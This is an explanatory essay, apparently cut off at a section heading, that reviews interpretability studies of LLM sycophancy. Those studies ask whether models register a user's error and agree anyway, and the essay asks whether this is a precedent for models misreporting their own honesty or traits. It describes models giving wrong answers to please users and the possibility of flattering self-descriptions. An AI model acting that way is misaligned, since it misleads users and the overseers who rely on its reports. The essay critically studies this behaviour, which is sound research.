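# Sycophantic answers that contradict a model's internal knowledge, and whether they are a precedent for misreported self-descriptions

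## The argument from sycophantic answers to self-descriptions

In research on large language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model that answers 6 when asked what 18 − 12 is might answer 5 if the user first writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5."

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* to illustrate how they label their data, not to report an answer a model gave. Their models almost never gave in to the user on sums this easy unless the researchers altered the models' internal activity. The behaviour does occur on harder material. When asked about popular misconceptions, one model went along with false information from the user in 49.8% of its answers.

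When asked about its character, a chat assistant will often call itself honest, harmless or unbiased. Such a statement about a model's own values, traits, abilities or likely behaviour is a self-description. If a model in the sycophancy experiments can answer 5 while internally representing 6, perhaps it can also give a flattering self-description, such as calling itself honest, while internally representing otherwise. Whether the experiments support this inference depends on what they measure.

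### How researchers isolate the behaviour

The relevant behaviour is *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model that would otherwise answer correctly gives a wrong answer to match one the user has stated or hinted at. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count, and neither does praise ("what an insightful question"), which Vennemeyer and colleagues treat as a separate behaviour.

Researchers detect sycophantic agreement by asking a model the same question twice. In the *neutral run*, the prompt contains only the question, and in the *opinion run*, it also contains a user's opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and added a line before each one, such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was a randomly chosen wrong option. Seven models of around seven billion parameters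 each agreed with the wrong option 63.7% of the time on average. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same design, though they call the opinion run the "deceptive run". They also write the beginning of the model's reply, up to "I believe the answer is (", so the model produces the answer letter next and the researchers know where to find it.

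A raw agreement rate mixes sycophancy with ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the user's option for lack of anything better to go on. Researchers therefore use a *knowledge screen*, keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly in the neutral run. Vennemeyer and colleagues set a demanding one. The right answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, even when the question is paraphrased. The model's probabilities must not be spread widely over the alternatives, and at least 80% of 50 random samples must be correct. They describe this as a working filter and don't claim that it defines knowledge. Chen and colleagues keep a question only if the model answers it correctly in the neutral run and then switches to the user's answer in the opinion run. That makes sense for studying a mechanism, but because their results cover only cases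 in which the model gave way, they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

The screen shows only that the model can answer correctly in the neutral run. The opinion run is a separate computation on a different text, so passing the screen does not show that the right answer is present anywhere in the model during that run.

### The first studies

The design goes back to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether Google's Flan-PaLM models would agree with about 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no user opinion in the prompt, every model except the smallest disagreed close to 100% of the time. When the prompt introduced a user who agreed with the sum (a professor of mathematics in the published example), the same models tended to switch to agreeing.

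Wei and colleagues concluded that the models followed the user despite knowing that the claim was wrong. They inferred this knowledge from the models' answers in the neutral run and did not examine the models' internals. When they retrained the models to ignore user opinions, the larger ones improved reliably only after the researchers had removed the training examples that a model could not judge on its own. They mention in a footnote that ChatGPT and Bard had shown little sycophancy in preliminary tests.

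Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Even a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions after a user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy partly to human raters, who tend to prefer answers that match their own views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has since narrowed that explanation. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest only.

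### Looking inside the model

Later studies open the model up, and their tools need some explaining. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. No layer replaces the vector it receives; each one adds its own output to it. The running total at one token position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and through which the layers pass results to one another. At layer $l$ and position $t$,

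$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(l)}$$

The MLP term comes from a block that processes each position separately. The Attn term is the summed output of the layer's *attention heads*, small components that move information between positions, always from earlier to later. In the arithmetic example, the user's "5" appears early in the prompt, but the model computes its answer at the last position. Only attention heads can move information about the "5" to that position, so much of the research on sycophancy focuses on them.

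After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies this step to the vector at an intermediate layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Researchers can then see 6 or 5 become more likely from layer to layer. The reading is approximate. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for teaching these methods to non-experts, note that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Chen and colleagues add that the lens cannot detect a signal that is not yet in the form of an answer. For example, a signal in the residual stream that meant "the user prefers the second option" could influence the output without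 appearing in the lens.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the vectors at a chosen layer and position, to read out some property. For truth, they collect activations while the model processes true and false statements and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{false}} - \bar{h}_{\text{true}}$$

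The probe then scores a new activation by how far it points along $w$. If the scores sort new claims correctly, the model contains an *error signal*, an internal pattern that separates false claims from true ones. Calling that pattern a belief needs further argument, partly because a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, relays a warning that a complex probe may pick out features the network never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution about what to infer from the mere presence of information in a network.

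To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. *Patching* copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher saves the residual stream at, say, layer 15 of the neutral run, starts the opinion run, overwrites the vector at the same place with the saved one and lets the model finish. If the answer swings from 5 back to 6, then whatever made the difference between the two runs had passed through that spot. Chen and colleagues put the effect on a scale. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the neutral-run answer minus the logit of the user's answer. Then

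$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{neutral}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch at layer $l$ had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the neutral run's preference.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying an activation from the neutral run into the opinion run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary for keeping the right answer, and neither result implies the other. They also warn that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, and that its results hold only for the kind of prompts in the experiment. When a patch from the neutral run restores the 6, the 6 may have come from the patch. So although the experiment locates where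 the opinion takes effect, it cannot by itself show that the opinion run contained the right answer all along.

*Ablation* is a cruder method in which the researcher removes a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, and checks whether the answer changes. A clear change shows that the component mattered, but not what information it carried. No change is hard to interpret, because other components may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup components compensated for about 70% of what the removed one had contributed.

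### Two ways of overstating oneself

The useful distinction for self-descriptions comes from personality testing. People who fill in questionnaires tend to make themselves look good, and the psychologist Delroy Paulhus separated two ways of doing so. In *impression management*, people shade a self-description for an audience while still representing the truth. For example, a job applicant might tick "I am never late" while remembering being late last Tuesday. This is a *misreport*, a statement that departs from what the speaker itself represents as true. In *self-deceptive enhancement*, people believe their overly favourable self-descriptions. Their answers are honest mistakes, and an applicant of this kind would make the same claim in a private diary.

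Suppose a model describes itself as honest and harmless but behaves otherwise. If this is impression management, the model has a more accurate internal representation of itself than the one it reports. A probe might detect that representation, and the self-description should change with the audience. If it is self-deceptive enhancement, the model has no more accurate representation to detect. Its activations would match the flattering self-description, so checking them would give false reassurance, and only the model's behaviour would reveal the error.

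Another possibility is that the model represents nothing about its own honesty and produces the sentence because training made it likely. Paulhus, who studied people, had less reason to consider this. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review research on giving psychological tests to models. By a model's "personality" or "values" they mean systematic patterns in its responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind them. They also ask whether a construct such as personality means the same thing for a model as for a person.

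### The four premises

The argument from sycophantic answers to self-descriptions runs as follows.

1. In the very run that gives the wrong answer, the model represents the right one.
2. It departs from the right answer because of what the user appears to want.
3. Models represent their own traits well enough to misreport them.
4. The same kind of process acts on self-descriptions.

If all four premises hold, at least some of a model's flattering statements about itself are misreports aimed at an audience, and "impression management" is the right name for them. Premises 1 and 2 supply the precedent, which concerns factual questions, and premises 3 and 4 extend it to a model's statements about itself. One can accept the precedent and still reject the extension.

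Premise 1 is about the opinion run, so accuracy in the neutral run cannot settle it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) names two possibilities. In "blind agreement", the model does not distinguish a user's false belief from a true one. In "registered-but-overridden", it recognises the error with the same machinery it uses for any false statement, but later components produce agreement regardless. Pandey also uses the word "lying", in a purely mechanistic sense that makes no claim about knowing or intent. Deciding between the two possibilities requires an internal reading from the opinion run, on questions that passed the knowledge screen, and evidence from patching or ablation that the model uses the signal being read. An error signal marks 5 as wrong but need not contain the right answer, 6. Such a signal might be enough to make the answer a misreport, but premise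 1 as worded requires the right answer itself.

Premise 2 is about causes, and a wrong answer in the opinion run may have more ordinary causes than a wish to please. The digit 5 occurs in the prompt, and the model may simply be repeating it. Or the model may be treating the opinion as evidence, since people who volunteer an answer are often right; Sharma and colleagues grant that how far a model should defer to a user is a nuanced question. The absurd sums of Wei and colleagues help to exclude this second explanation, because no testimony could make 1 + 1 = 956446 likely. The premise also needs experiments that hold the wrong answer fixed and vary who believes it, or what the user would be pleased to hear. If the model gives the wrong answer just as often when the 5 comes from a stranger or a misprint, the user's wishes are not causing the error.

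The sycophancy studies don't test premise 3 directly, because their questions, such as 18 − 12, are not about the model. Testing it would require measuring a trait such as honesty from the model's behaviour, since there is no answer key for it, and then showing that the model's internal representation of the trait matches the measurement. The match would also have to be closer than general knowledge about AI systems could explain. Otherwise, the model might only be repeating what people write about chatbots. The knowledge screen is of little help because it relies on a neutral run, and a question about the model's own honesty makes the desirable answer obvious even when nobody has stated an opinion.

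Premise 4 requires a shared process, and a surface resemblance is weak evidence for one. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise lie along nearly unrelated directions in a model's activations (a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same direction), and that amplifying one left the other almost unchanged. If two ways of pleasing the same user can be this separate, a model's flattery of itself could well be separate from both. The situations also differ, because a user who says 5 has put the wrong answer into the prompt, while a user who asks "are you honest?" has usually stated no view, so any pressure has to come from what the model infers about its audience. The most direct support for the premise would come from altering the components behind sycophantic agreement and finding that the model's self-descriptions move closer to its measured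 behaviour. Questionnaire answers that lean towards the desirable end of the scale would not be enough, because self-deceptive enhancement would produce the same lean.

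## The view that the model registers the error and agrees anyway

Premise 1 is that a model represents the right answer in the same run in which it gives the wrong one. The strongest case for this comes from Pandey, who tested twelve open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from five companies and concluded that they recognise a user's false belief as false and then agree with it.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt described a similar pattern in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models worked examples with wrong labels and found that the middle layers arrived at the right answer before attention heads in later layers copied the wrong label.

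### Finding the heads

Pandey compares two tasks. In the sycophancy task, the user gives an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The user's answer is wrong in half of the prompts and right in the other half. The second task asks whether a statement is true or false, without presenting it as anyone's belief. Pandey calls this task "factual lying", which is a confusing name because the model only has to judge the statement. Pandey reasons that if the same parts of the model respond to a mistaken user and to a false statement, the model is processing the user's mistake as a falsehood.

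For each task, Pandey ran 200 pairs of prompts, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted the average for true claims from the average for false ones. The difference is the kind of direction a simple truth probe uses.

The next step is to find the attention heads that contribute most to the difference. Pandey gives each head a score,

$$w = \left\lVert W_O\left(\bar{v}^{\text{false}} - \bar{v}^{\text{true}}\right)\right\rVert$$

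where $\bar{v}$ is the head's average output over prompts with a false or a true claim and $W_O$ is the matrix that converts this output into the vector the head adds to the residual stream. A head scores high if it writes something very different when the claim is false. The score measures the size of the difference and ignores its direction, so a head could score high on both tasks while writing unrelated things. Pandey checked the directions separately in six models and found that the top 20 heads wrote in broadly similar directions on the two tasks, with average cosines between 0.43 and 0.81. In most of these models, at least one of the 20 pointed slightly the other way.

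Pandey then listed the highest-scoring heads for each task and counted how many appeared on both lists. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 attention heads, each list had 15 heads, which is the square root of the total, rounded up. Two unrelated lists of that length would share about one head on average (15 × 15 / 208), but these shared 13. The two tasks used different trivia questions, so the heads can't have been responding to the same names and places.

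Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Some overlap above chance is expected because certain heads are active in almost any task. Lists for unrelated tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, overlapped at four to seven times the chance rate, while lists for tasks that involved judging correctness overlapped at 12 to 25 times. When Pandey replaced the true/false task on Gemma-2-2B with another that also required judging correctness, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads, but it fell to 5 when the replacement task didn't require this.

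A third task comes closer to lying in the ordinary sense. The prompt tells the model that it is a dishonest assistant and asks it to assert a wrong answer. Pandey ran this task on seven models, five of which appear here:

| Model | Attention heads | Length of each list | Shared by sycophancy and true/false | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 6 |
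| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 | 26 |

All of these overlaps are well above chance. But in five of the seven models, sycophancy and instructed lying share at most 40% of the listed heads, so the counts don't fully support the claim that the same heads are at work in both.

The same heads can also rank highly for two tasks even if the model uses them differently in each. To test for this, Pandey used path patching, which copies an activation along a single connection, such as from one head to a later head, and leaves everything else unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 such connections correlated at 0.993 between the sycophancy task and the true/false task. On Microsoft's Phi-4, which is seven times larger, the correlations were 0.988 to 0.995 across all three tasks. Patching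 from the shared heads in Phi-4 restored 90% to 102% of the difference between the true and the false condition, while patching from other heads restored almost none. This is much better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlapping lists, although Pandey compared connections between heads across the tasks in only these two models.

### Silencing the heads

When Pandey set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%. A model that had lost its knowledge would presumably also agree with more wrong opinions, but accuracy on the true/false task barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge.

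An accuracy of 69% is modest when guessing would give 50%, but it is high enough for a drop to be visible. Qwen2.5-32B gave a similar result, going from 68.5% to 67.5%. Qwen3-8B stayed at 50%, which is less informative because it started at chance.

If these heads had held the model's only information about what is true, accuracy should have collapsed. That information must therefore be available elsewhere, and the heads seem to pass on something derived from it that looks a lot like a verdict. When Pandey translated the shared direction into vocabulary, one end corresponded to words such as "neither" and "none", and the other to "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Such a signal may reflect the reply the model is about to give as much as the user's claim.

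The heads don't work against agreement in every model. In Qwen3-8B, silencing them lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. In another test, Pandey removed all the attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, and putting back only the two highest-ranked shared ones restored the model's usual rate of agreement. In Phi-4, putting back one head out of 1,600 raised agreement from 1% to 41%. The same heads can therefore push the answer in either direction, so it is too simple to describe them as an error signal that the rest of the model doesn't act on.

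In the largest models, removing the heads had little effect on agreement. Replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 points, which Pandey could not distinguish from the effect of removing random heads. Pandey attributes this to other components taking over. Projection ablation, which removes the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, had a clearer effect. It raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B.

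Other researchers agree only partly on where sycophancy is located. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues also found that interventions worked best on a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. But they reported only limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth, which Pandey attributes to differences in prompt wording. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël traced sycophancy in ten of eleven models to a single weight matrix in an MLP block. The attention-head and MLP findings may be compatible. When Pandey removed MLP blocks from Qwen2.5-72B one at a time, removing some of the late ones changed the answer a great deal but hardly affected the shared heads' output.

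### Retraining the model

If a model registers the error and something later overrides it, training could change how often the model agrees without changing the part that registers the error. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B can test this because they share the same pretrained weights and differ only in later training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in the older version to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Projection ablation raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. The newer model had more room for an increase, but its rise was also a larger share of what was possible (27 of 96.5 points, compared with 10.5 of 61). Pandey infers that the new training weakened the route to agreement and left the detection of errors in place.

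Pandey doesn't describe checking whether Llama-3.1 knew the answers, so some of the wrong answers it accepted may have been to questions it couldn't answer. But its successor, built on the same pretrained weights, rejected nearly all such claims. That suggests Llama-3.1 had most of the relevant knowledge too, unless the new training taught the successor more facts or made it more inclined to disagree.

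In a controlled experiment, Pandey retrained two small models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other. In the 1,000 pairs used, the favoured reply disagreed with users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right, so the models could not succeed by always disagreeing. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

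To test whether the error signal remained after the retraining, Pandey trained a probe to tell mistaken users from correct ones and applied it to plain true and false statements. The probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen false statement higher than a randomly chosen true one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.844 before the retraining and 0.836 after it in Mistral-7B, and 0.674 before and 0.648 after in Gemma-2-2B. Retraining on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled also left the AUROC almost unchanged.

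These results support part of Pandey's account. How often a model agrees can change greatly while the signal stays nearly the same, so the presence of the signal alone does not determine the answer. But the measurements are averages over many prompts for each model, whereas premise 1 is about the particular runs in which a model gives the wrong answer.

### Opinions with no right answer

Pandey also tested opinions, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." In the five models tested, many of the same heads ranked highly again, but their outputs differed. The direction for agreement on opinions was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual error, with cosines below 0.14 in absolute value. Silencing the shared heads on these prompts had small effects, positive in some models and negative in others.

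Pandey takes this to show that, when a fact is at stake, the heads carry a signal specific to factual error rather than a general signal about agreeing or disagreeing. The inference is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the models had disagreed with opinions more often. Gemma-2-2B agreed with more than 90% of the opinions and Qwen3-8B agreed with all of them, so those two models produced little disagreement that a general signal could reflect.

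The result may not hold for all models either. In a similar comparison, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* trained probes and steering vectors on one kind of sycophancy, factual or opinion, and tested them on the other. The two kinds had more unified representations in some models than in others.

### Whether the signal was present when the model gave in

Pandey writes that when these models agree with a false belief, they "register the error and agree anyway". The silencing experiment doesn't establish this. Silencing the heads raised agreement in Gemma-2-2B by 53 points, and those points come from prompts on which the intact model had resisted the user. So the heads help the model when it resists, but the experiment doesn't show that they also registered the error in the 28% of runs in which the model gave in without any intervention.

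Alternatively, the strength of the signal may vary between questions, and the model may agree when the signal is too weak or absent. Silencing the heads would then increase agreement, as it did, but in the runs that ended in agreement, the model would have agreed blindly because it had failed to register the error.

Choosing between these accounts requires activations taken only from runs that ended in agreement. Pandey's appendices show that the main measurements did not separate those runs from the rest. Pandey sorted the prompts by whether the user was wrong, regardless of the model's answer, and trained the probes on the same labels. At an agreement rate of 28%, the model would disagree in about 144 of 200 runs with a mistaken user. If the error signal were at full strength in those 144 runs and missing from the other 56, the average would still be 72% of full strength, and the same heads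 would still rank near the top. In Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with mistaken users 3.5% of the time, the "sycophancy direction" comes almost entirely from runs in which the model disagreed.

In one analysis, Pandey sorts runs by whether the model resisted or gave in, and applies the logit lens to three models. This measures how strongly the model leans towards one answer over its opposite at each layer, and Pandey reports the gap between the averages for the two groups of runs. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and shrank to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 6.6 and ended at 3.5. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the final layer, at 1.9. Pandey interprets the earlier peaks in the two smaller models as a sign that the right answer forms first and later layers override it.

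This interpretation doesn't follow from the gap. If the runs that gave in had represented the right answer in the middle layers and lost it later, the two groups should have looked alike in the middle and diverged towards the end. In Gemma and Mistral the groups differ most before the end, which fits better with the runs that gave in already being different by then. The gap also doesn't determine either group's average. A gap of 20 could come from averages of 25 and 5, with both groups leaning towards the right answer, or from 10 and −10. A separate curve for the runs that gave in would be much more useful.

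Two other results give Pandey's conclusion more support. Qwen3-8B agreed with the wrong opinion in 100% of the test runs, so the error signal in its activations can hardly come from runs in which it resisted. Yet it shared 25 of its 34 top heads with the true/false task, and the probe trained on mistaken users separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. At least one model therefore seems to distinguish wrong claims from right ones internally while agreeing with both.

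Qwen3-8B is an awkward example, though, because it also agreed with every opinion. It scored 50% on the true/false task, which is what a model would score on a balanced set by giving the same verdict every time. It may say yes to almost anything in these formats, whatever the user believes. It is also the model in which silencing the heads reduced agreement, so the heads were not suppressing agreement in this model.

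The other result comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe separated wrong-opinion prompts from right-opinion prompts with an AUROC of 0.949. If the activations in a share $x$ of the wrong-opinion runs looked just like those from right-opinion runs, the AUROC could be no higher than $1 - x/2$, so $x$ is at most about 10%. In a model that gave in on 40% of wrong-opinion prompts, the activations would therefore have to differ in at least three quarters of the runs that ended in agreement. The bound is weak for a model that rarely gives in. The probe may also be using some difference between right and wrong answers that isn't a belief that the user is wrong.

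Pandey also sets limits on the claim. The experiments use single exchanges, so they don't cover a user who keeps insisting. They also require access to a model's weights, which rules out closed commercial models. Pandey considers the probes research tools, not yet accurate enough to monitor a deployed system.

### Separating true agreement from false agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues call it genuine agreement when a user correctly says that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model repeats the 6. A sycophantic reply that repeats a user's 5 has the same form, so a model that internally represented only "I am agreeing with the user" could not distinguish the two.

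They used simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, such as which country a city is in, and kept only the items that passed their knowledge screen. They computed a direction for each kind of agreement, and one for praise, by taking the same kind of difference between average activations, measured at the end of the reply.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, reached a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and then moderately realigned in the later layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions distinguished the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Llama-3.3-70B showed a similar pattern. Its early layers classified 5,763 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements correctly and misclassified 4,213 as genuine, while its late layers classified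 9,251 correctly. Praise was separable by layer 8.

So the models seem to represent agreement first and whether it is correct later. This supports premise 1 in a way that Pandey's averages can't, because every sycophantic example contains the wrong answer and the knowledge screen makes it unlikely that the models agreed out of ignorance.

The researchers built the sycophantic replies into the dataset. These replies can't be a sample of what the models would have said, because without intervention the models almost never gave in on these questions. The measurements therefore show only that a model processing a reply that contains a false answer registers that the answer is false. A model that produced the false answer itself might be in a different state, since whatever led it to do so could also have weakened the signal.

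Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether the directions influence a model's replies by adding each one to the residual stream, a technique called steering. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the largest side effect on another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points. Steering towards praise was less selective in that model, with an effect of 38.8 points and a side effect of 7.9. They conclude that a model can control each behaviour independently.

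The small effect of steering one kind of agreement on the other is weaker evidence that the two are separate than it seems. Before steering, the model already agreed with every user who was right, so genuine agreement could not increase. A direction that simply meant "agree more" would also have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement unchanged. When the researchers steered away from genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement changed little, but it was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

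Their test on popular misconceptions avoids this problem because both rates could move. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to 52.7% and changed genuine agreement by 0.1 points. Steering in the opposite direction lowered sycophantic agreement to 45.3% and genuine agreement by 0.2 points. The steering was still somewhat selective, but the effects were small, and the researchers did not apply a knowledge screen in this test.

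*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) gives more reason for caution, because a steering direction built from a similar difference of averages captured agreement in general rather than sycophancy. Its effect on agreement with true claims also depended on the prompt's wording. For hard facts, steering reduced correct agreement by 30% with neutral prompts but only 3% with casual ones. The model's sycophancy also varied with wording, from 5% with neutral prompts to 93% with casual ones.

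Steering also suggests that the direction Vennemeyer and colleagues found for sycophantic agreement differs from Pandey's error signal. Removing Pandey's signal from Gemma-2-2B makes the model agree more, so the signal normally holds agreement back. Adding Vennemeyer and colleagues' direction also increases agreement. Their direction probably combines information that the claim is false with a tendency to repeat it anyway. Premise 1 requires that the model represent the right answer, and even a clean separation between the two kinds of agreement would be evidence only of an error signal.

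## The view that the user's opinion changes which answer the model retrieves

In Pandey's account, a model detects the user's mistake and agrees anyway. In a rival account, the user's opinion takes effect earlier, while the model is still retrieving an answer. A model told that 18 − 12 = 5 would then retrieve 5 without ever arriving at 6. If sycophantic agreement works this way, premise 1 is false, and the wrong answer is more like a mistake than a misreport.

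### A preference that doesn't form

Wang and colleagues traced the answer through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the seven models they tested. The seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with individual rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Wang and colleagues don't describe screening out questions the models couldn't answer, so these rates probably include many of them. Chen and colleagues, who did screen for knowledge, found that Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 32.8% of the questions it knew, even though they counted a question if any one of three wrong opinions changed the answer.

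To see when a preference appears, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and rescaled the logits of the four options into a *decision score*,

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

where $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, $l_{\max}$ and $l_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest of the four logits, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The favourite at each layer scores 1 and the least favoured option scores 0, however close together the logits are. With invented logits of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99, the first option scores 1, just as it would with 9, 2, 1 and 0. The score therefore shows how the options stand relative to each other but not how strong the preference is.

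In Llama, the right answer and the user's answer had similar average scores through the first ten layers, whether or not the user stated an opinion. The runs with and without an opinion separated between layers 16 and 19. The right answer then scored higher in the neutral run and the user's answer scored higher in the opinion run, with a turning point at about layer 19 of 32. In Qwen, the shift came at about layer 22.

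Wang and colleagues describe this result in two ways that don't fit together well. Their abstract attributes sycophancy to "a structural override of learned knowledge", which suggests that the model formed the right answer and then overrode it. When discussing the curves, they write that "the model never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" once the user has stated an opinion. The second description fits the curves better. If an override had occurred, the right answer should have risen first in the opinion run and fallen later.

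Premise 1 is about what the model represents during the run. One could defend the word "override" by taking "learned knowledge" to mean whatever the model's weights enable it to answer, but that would be a different claim from premise 1. Pandey cites this study as an earlier example of the override pattern, although its curves are better evidence for the rival account.

However, the curves are averages over questions that weren't screened for whether the model knows the answers. Questions it can't answer lower the right answer's average score in both runs, and a brief rise on some of the others might not show up in the average.

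The patching experiment can't show where the opinion took effect, or whether the right answer was present earlier in the opinion run. Wang and colleagues swapped activations at the layer where they judged the two runs to differ most, which was layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Copying Llama's activations from the neutral run into the opinion run cut its agreement with the user by 36%, and doing the reverse raised agreement to 47%. But layer 32 is Llama's last layer. After it, the model only turns the activations into logits, so swapping them there amounts to swapping the answers.

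### Separating the opinion from the lookup

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the opinion reaches the last position before the model looks the answer up. They started with 2,476 questions from 15 MMLU subjects in science, medicine and engineering, leaving out subjects such as mathematics that require several steps of computation. They then applied four screens:

1. The model picks the right letter in the neutral run.
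2. The researchers swap the letter of the right option with that of each wrong option in turn, leaving the text in place. The model has to follow the right text to its new letter.
3. They swap the texts and leave the letters in place, and the model again has to follow the right text.
4. At least one wrong opinion makes the model prefer the user's answer.

The second and third screens remove questions that the model answers by remembering a letter or favouring a position. The fourth limits the main analysis to runs in which the model gave in, a restriction that Pandey's main measurements don't have.

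The researchers also added a control, the *label-swapped run*. Suppose the right answer is (D) Helium, but the user says it is (B) Hydrogen, so the model answers B in the opinion run. In the label-swapped run, nobody states an opinion, but helium is now labeled B, and the model correctly answers B. The two runs produce the same letter for different reasons, so anything that happens only in the opinion run is probably due to the opinion, while anything that happens in both is probably part of ordinary answer lookup.

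Chen and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from the neutral run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. They measured the effect with the normalised logit difference, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. Suppose the logit of D minus the logit of B is 5 in the neutral run, −3 in the opinion run and −5 in the label-swapped run. The table shows the calculation for three patches using these invented numbers.

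| Layer of the patch | D minus B after patching the opinion run | Normalised | D minus B after patching the label-swapped run | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 14 | −1 | (−1 + 3) / 8 = 0.25 | −5 | 0 |
| 18 | 4.6 | (4.6 + 3) / 8 = 0.95 | 4 | (4 + 5) / 10 = 0.9 |

The patch at layer 14 weakens the preference for the user's answer but does not reverse it, since D minus B is still negative. The patch has no effect in the label-swapped run. Together, these results would mean that the user's opinion had reached the last position by layer 14 but the model had not yet retrieved an answer.

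The real measurements on Llama-3.1-8B followed this pattern. In the label-swapped run, the value stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to rise at about layer 12. The logit lens also showed the lookup starting at layer 17. Before that layer, the probability of each of the four options stayed close to 25%. Afterwards, the right answer rose in the neutral run and the user's answer rose in the opinion run. Chen and colleagues call the step that begins at layer 17 *answer retrieval* and report the same sequence, at different depths, in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

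So the opinion was in place about five layers before the model retrieved anything. In a strict override, the model would retrieve the right answer first, and the opinion would affect it afterwards.

### What the attention heads carry

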